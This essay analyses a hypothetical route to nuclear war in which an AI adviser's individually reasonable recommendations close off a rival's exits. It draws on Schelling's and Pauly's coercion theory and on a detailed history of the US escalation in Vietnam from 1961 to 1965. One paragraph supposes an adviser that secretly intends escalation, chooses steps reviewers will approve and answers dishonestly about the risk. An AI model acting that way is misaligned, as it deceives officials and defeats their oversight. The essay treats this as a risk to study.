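# Incremental escalation through individually reasonable recommendations

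## The claim, and what it assumes

Incremental escalation through individually reasonable recommendations is a hypothetical route to war between nuclear powers in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system only gives advice. The AI adviser serves one nuclear-armed state during a long dispute with another, and officials keep the formal decision. Over some months it recommends a sanction, a naval exercise, an arms sale to an ally and a firmly worded declaration, with a sound reason for each. The officials see nothing outrageous in each recommendation and approve it. The conflict escalates in intensity or scope, but never by much at once. Eventually the rival's leaders find that they can either accept a humiliating retreat or use force, and they choose force.

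A step is individually reasonable if a competent reviewer who saw only that measure and the current situation would approve it. The claim is that such steps can add up to a policy that the same reviewer would have rejected, and that step-by-step review will let the policy through. Under *step-by-step review*, officials approve or reject each recommendation by itself when the adviser makes it. Under *review of the series*, they judge it together with the steps already taken and those likely to follow. Requiring human approval is the standard remedy for a more familiar worry, a machine that launches missiles by itself. In this scenario humans approve every step, and whether their approval protects anyone depends on what they consider when they give it.

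### Exits

An exit is an option that ends a confrontation with consequences a state's leaders can accept. The leaders must also believe that it will end the confrontation. A withdrawal that would bring down the government does not qualify, nor does a minor concession if the leaders expect a new demand the week after.

Suppose state B has moved troops to a border it disputes with state A, and B's leaders now regret it. They start with four ways to back down. State A then takes four modest measures.

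| B's exit | A's measure, and the case for it | What becomes of the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the troops home quietly and call it the end of an exercise | A publishes photographs of the deployment, so that its allies can check its account | The whole world will watch the withdrawal and call it a retreat |
| Accept mediation by a neutral neighbour | A signs a defence agreement that the neighbour had asked for | B no longer trusts the neighbour as a mediator |
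| Trade a concession on the border for an end to sanctions | A's legislature ties the same sanctions to B's treatment of prisoners, a real abuse | A concession on the border no longer lifts the sanctions |
| Wait until attention moves elsewhere | A restricts exports of a component that B's army needs | Every month of waiting leaves B weaker |

Governments routinely take measures like these. None of the four takes anything from B by force, and the fourth is no harsher than the first. But B has three ways out after the first measure and none after the fourth. The danger of a measure therefore depends on what came before it, which a reviewer who judges each step on its own does not consider.

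The claim implicitly assumes that briefing papers describe a rival's forces and conduct but omit its ways of backing down. If the papers listed the ways B could still back down, the reviewer would notice when a measure removed the last one, even without knowing the history. B's leaders have no reason to consider the measures one at a time. They see the photographs, the agreement, the law and the export limits as a single policy, and they will draw conclusions about A's aims that would surprise the officials who approved the individual measures.

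### Commitment and salami tactics

Most of the strategic reasoning behind the claim is sixty years old. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling asked how a state makes others believe a threat that it would rather not carry out. He answered that it should get rid of its alternatives. An army with a bridge behind it may retreat, so the enemy keeps advancing in the hope that it will. If the army burns the bridge, the enemy has to decide what to do about an opponent who can only fight. Borrowing a phrase from accident law, Schelling said the advantage goes to the side that leaves the other with the "last clear chance" to avoid the collision. He argued that some options are an embarrassment, because an opponent who sees one will expect you to take it. This was his reply to the Pentagon of his day, which prized having many options.

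The old military advice was to leave the enemy a way to retreat. Schelling cites the Greek commander Xenophon, who placed his own men with their backs to a ravine to deter an attack, but left the defenders an escape route when he had to storm a hill. Sun Tzu gave the same advice: "Do not press a desperate foe too hard." An adviser that closes off a rival's exits breaks a rule soldiers have known for some 2,500 years. The puzzle is how competent people could break it without noticing.

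Schelling's account of salami tactics suggests how escalation can happen through small steps. The phrase means gaining an objective in slices, each too small to provoke the response that the whole would. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces it to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted in the late 1940s of having sliced away his domestic rivals this way. Schelling thought a child must have invented the tactic. A child who is told not to go in the water will sit on the bank with his feet in. If his parents allow that, he stands up, since no more of him is wet than before. Then he wades about without going deeper, then goes a little deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. The method works because nobody can define a commitment in full detail. The other side will not react below some threshold, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is.

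Slow pressure has a similar advantage. Schelling observed that landlords seldom throw tenants out by force when they can turn off the water and wait. In June 1945, French troops occupying part of northern Italy announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman cut off supplies to the French army until the troops withdrew.

The claim about AI advisers involves the same mechanism, but a different party is deceived. The parents in Schelling's story represent an adversary whose resistance wears away, whereas here they represent the adviser's own government, which has a firm rule against provoking a nuclear power but approves another small escalation each week. The adversary's resistance does not weaken. Schelling recognized this possibility too, writing that salami tactics do not always work and that the Soviet Union kept adding to its provocation in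 Cuba, either unaware that American tolerance had a limit or hoping that it would grow.

### Why yielding has to end the pressure

A rival under pressure can always give in, but giving in is not a permanent way out. Schelling gave two reasons for this, and more recent research has developed the second.

His first reason concerns humiliation. He distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop an opponent from starting something, from what he called compellence, which aims to make the opponent act. A state that gives in to deterrence does nothing, and can say it never meant to act. A state that gives in to compellence has to act publicly after a threat. Schelling's example is the American base at Guantánamo, whose water Fidel Castro's government had cut off. If the Americans had left for that reason, everyone would have seen it as a surrender. If a drought had dried up the supply and made the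 base too expensive, they could have left with their dignity intact. Pressure can therefore make it harder for an opponent to do what the pressure is meant to encourage. Schelling saw this in the bombing of North Vietnam, which gave Hanoi a stronger motive to comply but also made complying more humiliating.

The second reason is that a promise of restraint is harder to believe in compellence. "One more step and I shoot" is a threat only if it carries a promise not to shoot if the other person stops. But someone who has already forced you back a mile may well try to force you back another. The political scientist Reid Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that even severe and believable threats fail without this promise, which he calls coercive assurance. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), defines the *assurance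 dilemma* as the problem that whatever a state does to make its threat more credible makes its promise of restraint less credible.

Pauly lists three grounds on which a target may expect punishment even if it complies. The coercing state may have several demands attached to the same punishment. Several states may be applying pressure, and satisfying one may not satisfy the rest. Or a concession may reveal something that invites the next demand. Iraq in the 1990s is his starkest case. Iraq destroyed its programme for weapons of mass destruction and admitted inspectors, though it would not come entirely clean, and its leadership came to believe that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Libya went the other way in 2003. The invasion of Iraq made American threats as credible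 as threats can be, and Muammar Qaddafi answered them with requests for assurance. He gave up his nuclear programme after Washington and London had worked to convince him that he would not be next. (Eight years later their aircraft helped to overthrow him, which cannot have made the next such promise easier to believe.)

In the invented case of A and B, the sanctions law attached a second demand to an existing punishment, which is the first item on Pauly's list. B could then no longer end the punishment by meeting the first demand alone. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that the credibility of a promise to stop depends on the coercing state's power and on its reputation for restraint. A state that takes another modest measure every few weeks weakens that reputation, whatever the merits of each measure. Its officials may sincerely intend to stop once B complies, but B can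 judge that intention only by what the state has done.

### Whose exits, and whose intention

Steps that remove a rival's exits are easy to confuse with steps that remove one's own. Burning the bridge removes one's own exits. So does *escalation of commitment*, the habit of putting more into a failing course because of what one has already put in. The story of US troops in Vietnam is mostly about a state removing its own exits too. A state can trap itself this way while its enemy remains free to negotiate, wait or go home. There is plenty of evidence that governments gradually entangle themselves, but it does not show that they gradually corner their rivals.

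The island of Quemoy, just off the Chinese coast, shows both processes at work on one state. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held it, and the United States had drifted into a commitment to help defend it. Chiang moved many of his best troops there, where he could not easily evacuate them, which made retreat harder for both him and the United States. Beijing then kept up enough military pressure to make any American withdrawal look like flight. Schelling remarked that almost everyone in America would have been relieved if an earthquake had sunk the island. The United States stayed, and more Chinese pressure only made it more determined to stay. Moderate pressure from a rival had closed off a nuclear power's graceful way out without causing a war.

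Leaders can also use AI to deliberately remove their own ways out. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) considers how automation could make nuclear threats more effective. Nikita Khrushchev made a similar threat in 1959, when he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Using automation to limit one's own options presents different dangers from an adviser that corners somebody else.

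An adviser may *intend* the outcome, selecting steps because they lead there, or its advice may *drift* toward it, with each step selected for some nearer benefit, such as firmer deterrence this month, without tracking the rival's remaining ways out. Drift requires much less of the system. It needs no hidden aim or skill at predicting foreign leaders, only a consistent bias toward pressure. Experiments with language models in simulated nuclear crises can test whether current systems have that bias. An adviser that intended the result would be rarer and harder to detect. It could choose steps that reviewers were likely to approve, and officials who asked it whether the series was becoming dangerous could not rely on its answer.

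The usual terms for escalation don't capture this difference. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, set out the standard categories in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, inadvertent when the state did not foresee that its actions would cause it, and accidental when it results from mistaken or unauthorised acts. Because these categories refer to the intentions of states, a crisis would count as inadvertent if an adviser with its own aim led an unwitting government into it, just as it would if the advice had drifted that way without any such aim.

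### What would have to be true

The claim makes at least three assumptions: an adviser influences many decisions, reviewers assess those decisions one at a time, and a rival fights when cornered.

The evidence on influence from 2025 and 2026 shows that AI is widely used in military work, but it includes rather little about strategic advice. Marion Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, describes military AI as mainly decision support and reports concern that people lack the time and autonomy to assess its recommendations, for example in selecting targets. According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed during the 2026 war with Iran that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to process data, and said that work which once took hours or days now took seconds. He added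 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Choosing targets is very different from choosing sanctions, deployments and declarations, which are the decisions that remove a rival's ways to back down.

AI may influence nuclear decisions indirectly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, John Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. He was more worried about AI use outside those systems and procedures. US federal agencies were already piloting generative AI, and its output could influence assessments that later reach nuclear planners, sometimes without attribution. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any such use. The question has since become more pressing because, as Rana Agahi (2026) points out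 in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, the United States is modernising its nuclear command and communications. No public evidence shows one AI system advising a nuclear government throughout a dispute, so the first assumption is a forecast, though not a far-fetched one.

Governments' promises have concerned the final decision in a chain of escalation. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and by mid-2025, on SIPRI's count, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had said something similar. Donald Trump and Xi reached a somewhat broader agreement when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI,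 and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Efosa Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise treats human launch authority as a broad principle that still needs operational safeguards.

The scenario satisfies all these promises. A human approves the photographs, a human signs the agreement and, if it comes to that, a human decides on the missiles. The American wording of 2022 covers the earliest stage of a decision, since it requires a human "in the loop" for actions critical to *informing* a president's nuclear decisions as well as executing them, but nobody would count an export restriction as such an action. SIPRI's paper adds that AI support tends to leave people in the process while undermining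 the conditions in which they can exercise judgement, partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without scrutiny. This doesn't prove that officials review one step at a time. Governments employ people whose job is to keep the whole dispute in view, and how often they succeed is a historical question.

The third assumption is the weakest. Pauly's research predicts that a target with no way out will defy demands, but defiance can mean enduring sanctions for a decade, as Iraq did. His detailed cases also involve stronger states confronting weaker ones over nuclear programmes, not two established nuclear powers confronting each other. Sometimes a threatened state does attack. In 1950 China warned the United States against occupying all of North Korea, the Americans failed to understand, and Chinese armies attacked. Sometimes it backs down. In October 1962 Soviet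 ships heading for Cuba met an American blockade, and Moscow accepted the embarrassment of recalling them. But Moscow was not quite cornered. The blockade left its ships room to turn back, and a few days later John F. Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey to settle the larger dispute over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The claim does not require every cornered rival to fight, because even a modest chance of that between nuclear powers would be bad enough.

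No author appears to have set out the whole scenario. Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang come closest in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), which warns that decision-makers may find themselves "more trapped by AI advice than empowered to navigate crises". But their worked example is a single plan for a limited strike, in which faulty software underrates the risk to the enemy's nuclear command posts. Alice Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, trace one false warning through a series of safeguards and ask how likely it is that all of them fail. Shanahan writes of small errors that compound across connected systems. All of these accounts start from a mistake, whereas the claim does not require a mistake in any single recommendation. It is an inference from separate literatures on bargaining, coercion and military AI. Because no AI case is on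 record, the evidence for it has to begin with disputes in which the advisers were human.

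## US troops in Vietnam, 1961 to 1965

The American ground war in Vietnam is the usual example of a government reaching disaster by small steps, and one of the best documented. In late 1961 the United States had fewer than a thousand military advisers in South Vietnam, where it supported the government against the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas backed by North Vietnam. By the end of 1965 it had more than 184,000 troops there. The political scientist Richard Betts (1983) notes in *Misadventure Revisited* that since the Korean War, American policy had aimed both to prevent a communist takeover and to stay out of another major war in Asia. These aims did not seriously conflict until 1965, when South Vietnam seemed about to lose.

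Much of the evidence comes from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war that the Defense Department compiled in the late 1960s and a contributor leaked to the press in 1971. Their *Phase I in the Build-Up of U.S. Forces* includes a dated list of the proposals, objections and approvals of 1965. It draws on the files of the Secretary of Defense, so it documents what the advisers recommended far better than what President Lyndon Johnson thought. The early troop figures below come from Betts, and those for 1965 from the Pentagon Papers.

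| Date | US troops | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| November 1961 | 948 | Advisers in the country |
| January 1962 | 2,646 | Advisers in the country |
| Late 1963 | about 16,000 | Advisers in the country |
| 1964 | 23,000 | Advisers in the country |
| 20 April 1965 | 33,000 | Troops already in the country |
| 20 April 1965 | 82,000 | Total that officials proposed that day |
| 28 July 1965 | 125,000 | Total that Johnson announced |
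| 30 July 1965 | 193,587 | Total in the military's plans |
| 31 December 1965 | 184,314 | Troops in the country |

### Kennedy's advisers

In November 1961 General Maxwell Taylor and Walt Rostow, a White House aide, proposed sending combat troops to save South Vietnam from collapse. According to a summary by Leslie Gelb, who later directed the Pentagon Papers, John F. Kennedy's senior officials told the president to accept the whole proposal and make an unequivocal commitment, or expect little improvement. Kennedy compromised, sending no combat units but nearly tripling the number of advisers by January. That year he had also faced the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs, a grim summit with Khrushchev, a crisis over Berlin and setbacks in Laos. Betts suggests that without these events Kennedy might have felt freer to do less in Vietnam.

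George Ball, soon to be the second-ranking official at the State Department, thought the proposal would lead to a large war. The historian Mark White writes in *George Ball's Dissent in the 1960s* that Ball told Kennedy the United States would have 300,000 men in the paddies and jungles within five years. Kennedy answered that he was "crazier than Hell". Ball's figure was too low, but he was forecasting the result of a plan that Kennedy did not adopt. Kennedy had chosen what looked like the safe middle course. That choice and each later increase in advisers looked safe because advisers took few casualties and could go home.

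A decision in August 1963 probably committed the United States to Vietnam more than the number of troops there did. With Kennedy's approval, Ball and two colleagues at the State Department sent a telegram to Saigon about South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem. It said that unless Diem broke with his brother, Washington would not discourage the generals plotting against him. The generals killed Diem that November. A series of short-lived governments followed, and White argues that the American part in the coup increased Washington's sense of responsibility for them. The United States could have left with some embarrassment if it had only lent advisers, but leaving was harder after it had helped bring about the new regime.

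### Two battalions for Da Nang

In February 1965 the United States began bombing North Vietnam, partly from an air base at Da Nang, in the north of South Vietnam. The Viet Cong had attacked another base, Bien Hoa, the previous November. The deputy to General William Westmoreland, the American commander, inspected Da Nang, doubted that South Vietnamese troops could protect it, and recommended sending a Marine brigade. Westmoreland cut this to two battalions, with a third waiting offshore, and made the request on 22 February.

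The request was very reasonable, because a base used by bombers needs guarding. Taylor, by now the ambassador in Saigon, still raised many objections in a cable to Washington, which the Pentagon Papers' *Marine Combat Units Go to DaNang, March 1965* summarises. He warned that the deployment would reverse a long-standing policy against sending ground combat units. The South Vietnamese would try to hand over other ground tasks, and each task would bring a request for more men. Using the Marines to hunt guerrillas would become more and more attractive, and they would do it badly, as the French had. Although Taylor predicted this escalation, in the same cable he judged the deployment by itself and supported sending one battalion, because guarding a base was a legitimate job for American troops.

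Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, replied to some of Taylor's points by citing the Marines' record against guerrillas and saying that their presence would free South Vietnamese soldiers for the field. He did not answer the prediction that more requests would follow. Washington approved both battalions within four days of Westmoreland's request, and 3,500 Marines landed on 8 March. Westmoreland's headquarters had claimed that the Marines would free four South Vietnamese companies, a tank platoon and a battalion still in training, but in its report for March it counted two companies freed. The Marines did not believe they had enough men or enough freedom of movement to secure the base.

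The Da Nang volume contradicts itself on whether officials saw the landing as part of a series. Its summary lists Taylor among the officials who regarded it as an isolated measure, with Westmoreland as the exception. Its outline says that Taylor and Westmoreland both expected more troops to follow, while nearly everyone in Washington saw the landing as "a one-time shot". Taylor's cable supports the outline. The finding about Washington rests partly on what officials left out of their papers. For instance, McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, did not mention ground troops in a major policy paper he wrote on 7 February, but that is weak evidence of what he privately expected. Quite a few newspaper writers, who had no access to any of these papers, guessed that more troops would come.

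### "More active use"

More requests soon followed. On 15 March Johnson urged the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to find ways to "kill more VC". Two days later Westmoreland asked for a battalion to guard an airfield at Phu Bai, where he wanted to move helicopters because Da Nang was congested. On 20 March the Joint Chiefs proposed sending three divisions, two American and one South Korean, to fight the Viet Cong directly.

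That week John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, drafted *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam* (McNaughton, 1965) for his superior, Robert McNamara. He wrote that policy seemed to be drifting. Officials mostly agreed that efforts inside South Vietnam would not prevent its collapse, yet they had rejected all three remedies. Bombing the North hard enough to break its will risked a wider war and might not work. Large troop deployments recalled Korea and the French defeat. A negotiated exit would probably be humiliating. McNaughton called this a "trilemma" and weighted American aims: 70% to avoid a humiliating defeat that would damage America's reputation as a guarantor, 20% to keep territory out of Chinese hands, and 10% to give the South Vietnamese a better life.

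McNaughton also asked how each course could be stopped. The bombing had what he called circuit breakers, because the United States could level it off and say that the purpose had always been to interrupt supplies. For ground troops he found "no obvious circuit-breakers", since withdrawing them, or even moving them to Thailand, would mean admitting defeat. He nonetheless recommended preparing to deploy them, along with starting quiet talks. If 70% of the purpose was to avoid humiliation, and sending troops made leaving more humiliating, then each deployment would strengthen the main reason for the next.

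Johnson met his advisers on 1 and 2 April. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 328* (1965) records that he approved two more Marine battalions, 18,000 to 20,000 support troops, and a change in the Marines' mission "to permit their more active use". According to the Pentagon Papers' account of the debate, he chose this cautious expansion over withdrawal, much heavier bombing, and the three divisions the Joint Chiefs wanted. A small deployment would test whether American troops could fight guerrillas, which some people doubted, and the front was quiet enough to allow the test. John McCone, the director of the CIA, objected that sending more combat troops without heavier bombing would leave the United States stuck in a war it could not win.

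A small trial is easy to defend and, on paper, easy to end, but this one was never run. McNamara, Taylor, Westmoreland and others met in Honolulu on 20 April and agreed to propose raising American strength from 33,000 to 82,000. The Marines had not yet been seriously tested, because Washington and Saigon were still working out the rules for using them. The support troops had also made further expansion easier. Taylor had told the State Department on 12 April that these troops could do some of the preliminary work for additional forces, and he asked for 5,000 more engineers to do it properly.

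The plan did keep a way out. Taylor wanted the troops in enclaves on the coast, from which they could help the South Vietnamese up to 50 miles away, and the Pentagon's historians read the position, with the sea behind the troops, as showing a wish for an early departure. (Unlike Xenophon's men at the ravine, they could leave by ship.)

The April memorandum told officials to avoid publicity about the changes and said that Johnson wanted people to understand them as "gradual and wholly consistent with existing policy". After Honolulu, the State Department told Taylor that it meant to announce the deployments individually rather than the whole programme at once. The men who had agreed on the programme knew all of it, but they disclosed it to the public in parts. This put American voters in roughly the same position as the parents in Schelling's story of the child at the water's edge.

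### July 1965

The quiet ended in May, and the Viet Cong destroyed several South Vietnamese battalions. In June, South Vietnam's generals forced out the civilian prime minister, for whom Taylor had had high hopes. On 7 June Westmoreland asked for a total of 44 American and allied battalions. The Joint Chiefs asked whether that would convince the enemy that it could not win. Westmoreland replied that nothing the United States did in the next six months was certain to change the enemy's plans, but that 44 battalions should prevent a collapse.

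Three papers set out the choices for Johnson. *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam* (Ball, 1965), dated 1 July, argued for leaving. Ball argued that the conflict was a civil war among Vietnamese while Americans only advised, but that once large American units fought in it, they would suffer heavy casualties in a countryside where they were not wanted. After that, the United States could not stop short of complete success without national humiliation, and he thought humiliation more likely than success. He called this "a well-nigh irreversible process". He wanted to settle for less than the stated objectives "while we still have the freedom of maneuver to do so", and he believed that his colleagues had greatly exaggerated the harm a compromise would do.

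William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for the region and McGeorge's brother, proposed what he called a middle way: holding the force at 85,000, continuing to experiment from the coast, and looking for a graceful exit through diplomacy. The third paper, *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965* (McNamara, 1965), listed three courses: cut losses and withdraw, hold on with about 75,000 men while the position probably grew weaker, or expand substantially. McNamara recommended expanding. He also wrote that "troops once committed as a practical matter cannot be removed", and concluded that the war would test American endurance as much as Vietnamese. McNamara and Ball agreed that the step was close to irreversible. Ball thought this was a reason to refuse it, while McNamara treated it as one of the conditions under which the country would have to fight.

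Johnson seems to have decided before he received McNamara's formal memorandum. On 17 July, while McNamara was still in Saigon, his deputy told him that the president meant to go ahead with 34 American battalions. In the memorandum, dated 20 July, McNamara asked for about 175,000 men. Vassar's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson* shows that he also told the president that perhaps 100,000 more might be necessary in early 1966. On 28 July Johnson announced a total of 125,000, said that he would send more if required, and declined to call up the reserves. Two days later, the Joint Chiefs' plans included 193,587 men.

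The Pentagon Papers conclude that the main participants "knew the choices and understood the consequences" in July 1965. They saw sending the 44 battalions as entering a land war in Asia, though most of them had not seen the Da Nang landing that way, and they expected to send more troops afterwards. The Defense Department's historians wrote this when the force had reached 525,000 and victory, as they put it, was not yet in sight.

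### The quagmire debate

Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had served in Kennedy's White House, gave the best-known account of how this happened. He wrote in *The Bitter Heritage* that each step "was reasonably regarded at the time as the last that would be necessary". Others called this the quagmire thesis, likening the war to a swamp that the country walked into because each step looked like the one that would reach firm ground.

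James Thomson, who had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House, remembered in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) planners in late 1964 who thought that six weeks of air strikes would bring North Vietnam to ask for talks. When somebody asked what would happen if it did not, the answer was another four weeks. In 1965 and 1966, Thomson and his friends kept telling each other that there would surely be a conference within six months, since the war could not simply go on.

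Gelb disagreed, first in an article called *Vietnam: The System Worked* and then in a letter to the *New York Review of Books* in December 1971. He made three claims. First, American leaders went on mainly because they thought it vital, for prestige abroad and politics at home, not to lose Vietnam to communism, and their forecasts of success or failure mattered less. Second, they never really sought a military victory. They did what they thought "minimally necessary at each stage" to avoid losing, which meant turning down both the generals who promised victory and the officials who wanted to leave. Third, they knew these measures would not win the war, but they hoped persistence would make Hanoi give up.

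The second proposition has the best evidence. Gelb observed that only the largest proposals came with promises of victory, and presidents rarely accepted those. Kennedy accepted half of Taylor's package. Johnson rejected the eight-week bombing campaign the Joint Chiefs wanted and approved its targets over four years instead. A president who believed that one more step would win the war would have had little reason to keep choosing steps that his own advisers said would not win it. Gelb argued that as both sides raised the stakes, the minimum necessary step became, in practice, escalation.

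Schlesinger replied two weeks later. He apologised for misreading Gelb and agreed that concern for American prestige had mattered more than any prediction about the outcome. But he did not see why Gelb's account excluded his own. Gelb accepted that the process went step by step. He had also conceded that most intelligence reports were ambiguous enough to encourage those who wanted to escalate, so Schlesinger asked in what sense anyone had foreseen the quicksand. Schlesinger still thought that Kennedy had expected to beat a small insurgency, and that Johnson found it inconceivable that the greatest power in the world could not deal with "night-riders in black pajamas". Each man admitted that he could well be wrong about what the presidents had wanted.

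The two of them were arguing about the whole war at once, and the documents give different answers for different steps. In March 1965 Schlesinger's description fits most of Washington well enough, though it does not fit Taylor or Westmoreland. For July it cannot be right. Westmoreland had told McNamara that he would need 24 more battalions in 1966 merely to take the initiative, and McNamara had told Johnson to expect another 100,000 men. Nobody who had read those papers could have thought the July decision the last. (Gelb directed the study that found that officials understood the consequences, so its verdict is not independent support for his own view. The cables and memoranda it reproduces are.)

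Gelb and Betts developed the argument into a book, *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979). They argued that the system worked, even though the policy failed, because presidents heard the warnings, knew the risks and pursued the goal that nearly everyone shared. Their publisher describes the presidents as "under no illusion about the outcome", a stronger claim than Gelb made in 1971, when he wrote that leaders went on with a mixture of hope and doom and that very few pictured what 1968 would be like. Betts thinks that Johnson might have disengaged in early 1965 if he had known for certain that gradual pressure would fail. But Johnson distrusted the military's bleakest estimates, which some of his civilian officials took for a bargaining tactic.

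### Rules that produce a stalemate

Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the Pentagon Papers and leaked them, wanted to know what a president would have to be following for the record to come out as it did. Ellsberg (1972), in *Papers on the War*, proposed three rules for moments of crisis:

1. Do not lose South Vietnam to the communists, or seem likely to, before the next election.
2. Unless the first rule requires it, do not take any of ten drastic measures. The list begins with bombing South Vietnam or Laos, bombing North Vietnam and sending combat troops, and continues through calling up the reserves to an invasion of the North and nuclear weapons.
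3. Choose whatever minimises the risk of loss over the next six months. If that risk remains significant, break as few of the prohibitions as will make it very small, roughly in the order of the list.

Under these rules, a president facing a crisis breaks the next prohibition or two, and the danger recedes. Officials then become more cheerful and adopt more ambitious goals. The enemy increases its effort to match, the danger returns, and the president has fewer prohibitions left to break. Ellsberg called the result "an escalating military stalemate", a phrase he borrowed from McNaughton.

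Much of what happened in 1965 fits Ellsberg's rules. Johnson bombed the North before he sent combat troops, and in July he sent the troops without calling up the reserves. There was also a interval of optimism. Westmoreland's headquarters reported in April that South Vietnam "may have actually turned the tide at long last", about six weeks before he asked for the 44 battalions. But Ellsberg derived the rules from the same decisions they explain, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The election in the first rule is also doubtful. In July 1965 the next presidential election was more than three years away, and Gelb thought that fear for American prestige abroad explained more than fear for the president's job. The fear of losing explains the step-by-step escalation just as well without the election.

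*The Desperate Proposal Pattern* (Ellsberg, 1999) describes a recurring form of advice that Ellsberg also noticed while collecting documents on the decisions of 1961. The adviser says that the recommended course is the only one with any chance of winning, or the only one that avoids clear defeat in the short run, or both. He does not say how large the chance is, or how bad it would be to try it and fail. Ellsberg found that such advice was usually accepted. It makes sense only for someone who gives every victory the value 1 and every defeat the value 0.

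Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving now means a defeat with losses of 10, while escalating gives a one-in-five chance of victory with no losses and a four-in-five chance of a later defeat with losses of 100. Escalating then leads to average losses of 80, so a president who weighs losses will leave. A president who considers only victory and defeat will escalate, because leaving gives him no chance of victory. He would escalate even if the later defeat meant losses of 1,000. He will make the same choice in the next crisis, and in each one after it, as long as someone can offer him any chance of victory.

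Ball's memorandum of July 1965 attacked the practice of treating all defeats as equally bad. He distinguished an early defeat, which would do short-term damage, from a late one, which would be a catastrophe, and he asked the president to choose the early one. The advice in favour of expansion was somewhat better than Ellsberg's pattern suggests. McNamara said that the war would be long and that casualties would rise, and McNaughton even estimated the probability of success. Johnson had enough information to compare the consequences properly, but he expanded the war anyway, much as he would have if all defeats were equally bad.

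### Seeing the series and going on

Later historians have mostly moved away from the idea that Johnson stumbled. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *President Johnson Approves an Expansion of the Marines' Mission*, an official American account, summarizes the debate. Some historians think Johnson felt he had no choice, given what he could reasonably know and assume. Others, especially in more recent work, reject this as the "inevitability thesis". They argue that he had alternatives and knew it, that neither his own credibility nor the country's was really at stake in 1964 and 1965, and that his officials may well have understood this. Gelb held that presidents kept going because they saw no acceptable alternative, so this second view contradicts him as well as Schlesinger. Betts is more sympathetic to the presidents. He wrote that even with hindsight, nobody knows how they could have avoided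 a disastrous war except by accepting what looked at the time like a disastrous defeat.

Historians still disagree about whether the consequences of withdrawing would have been acceptable, but hardly anyone now argues that Johnson failed to see where the July decision led. That matters for the claim about AI advisers, which is that a dangerous policy can get through because officials review it one step at a time. In July 1965 officials came close to reviewing the whole series. They had the earlier steps, a forecast of the later ones and a written warning that the process was nearly irreversible, and they still approved the step. The fault lay in the standard they applied at each stage, which was whether the measure was the least that would prevent defeat for now. A reviewer who uses that standard will approve the next step even if he sees the whole series. Showing officials the complete series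 would have helped most in February and March, when Washington was considering two battalions and nobody answered the prediction that further requests would follow.

The people who could see the series had similar difficulty with their own objections. By White's count, Ball attended twenty-five meetings on Vietnam with Kennedy after warning him in November 1961, and did not repeat the warning at any of them. He helped draft the resolution of August 1964 that gave Johnson authority to use force. In February 1965, when Johnson decided to retaliate for an attack on an American base, Ball was silent again because he thought an objection would certainly fail. Thomson called this the "effectiveness" trap, in which an official gives way on the present issue so that people will listen to him on a later one. Each silence was sensible by itself. Thomson adds that by the time Ball was objecting consistently,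 his colleagues had made him the official devil's advocate, so they could hear him out, feel they had been fair, and carry on.

The psychologist Barry Staw took the title for his well-known 1976 experiment on escalation of commitment from a Vietnam protest song. Most of the ways out of the war that disappeared between 1961 and 1965 were America's own. North Vietnam had bases at home and supply routes through Laos and Cambodia, and it could still fight on or slow down as it liked. McNamara's 1965 paper included a CIA estimate of how Hanoi might ease off if the war went badly: it could agree to a conference, reduce the fighting, or have the Viet Cong suspend operations and wait for pressure from American opinion. William Bundy worried that 44 battalions would look like an ultimatum and provoke a dire response. Hanoi responded by increasing infiltration from the North at a pace it chose.

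McNamara's remark that troops could not in practice be removed remained true for about as long as American leaders thought defeat would be worse than continuing the war. The last troops left in 1973, after more than 58,000 Americans had died. The withdrawal agreement let North Vietnamese forces stay in the South, and Saigon fell in 1975.

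## The bombing of North Vietnam and the risk of war with China

The ground war mostly made it harder for the United States to withdraw, while the bombing of North Vietnam put pressure on governments that could greatly widen the war. China bordered North Vietnam, supplied it, and had tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. The Soviet Union also supplied North Vietnam and had a defence pact with China. American officials approved targets a week or two at a time, and some of their choices took American aircraft closer to things China might fight to protect. In January 1966 George Ball worked out where the whole series of target decisions was leading, including steps nobody had yet taken, and warned the president.

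### A threat that had to grow

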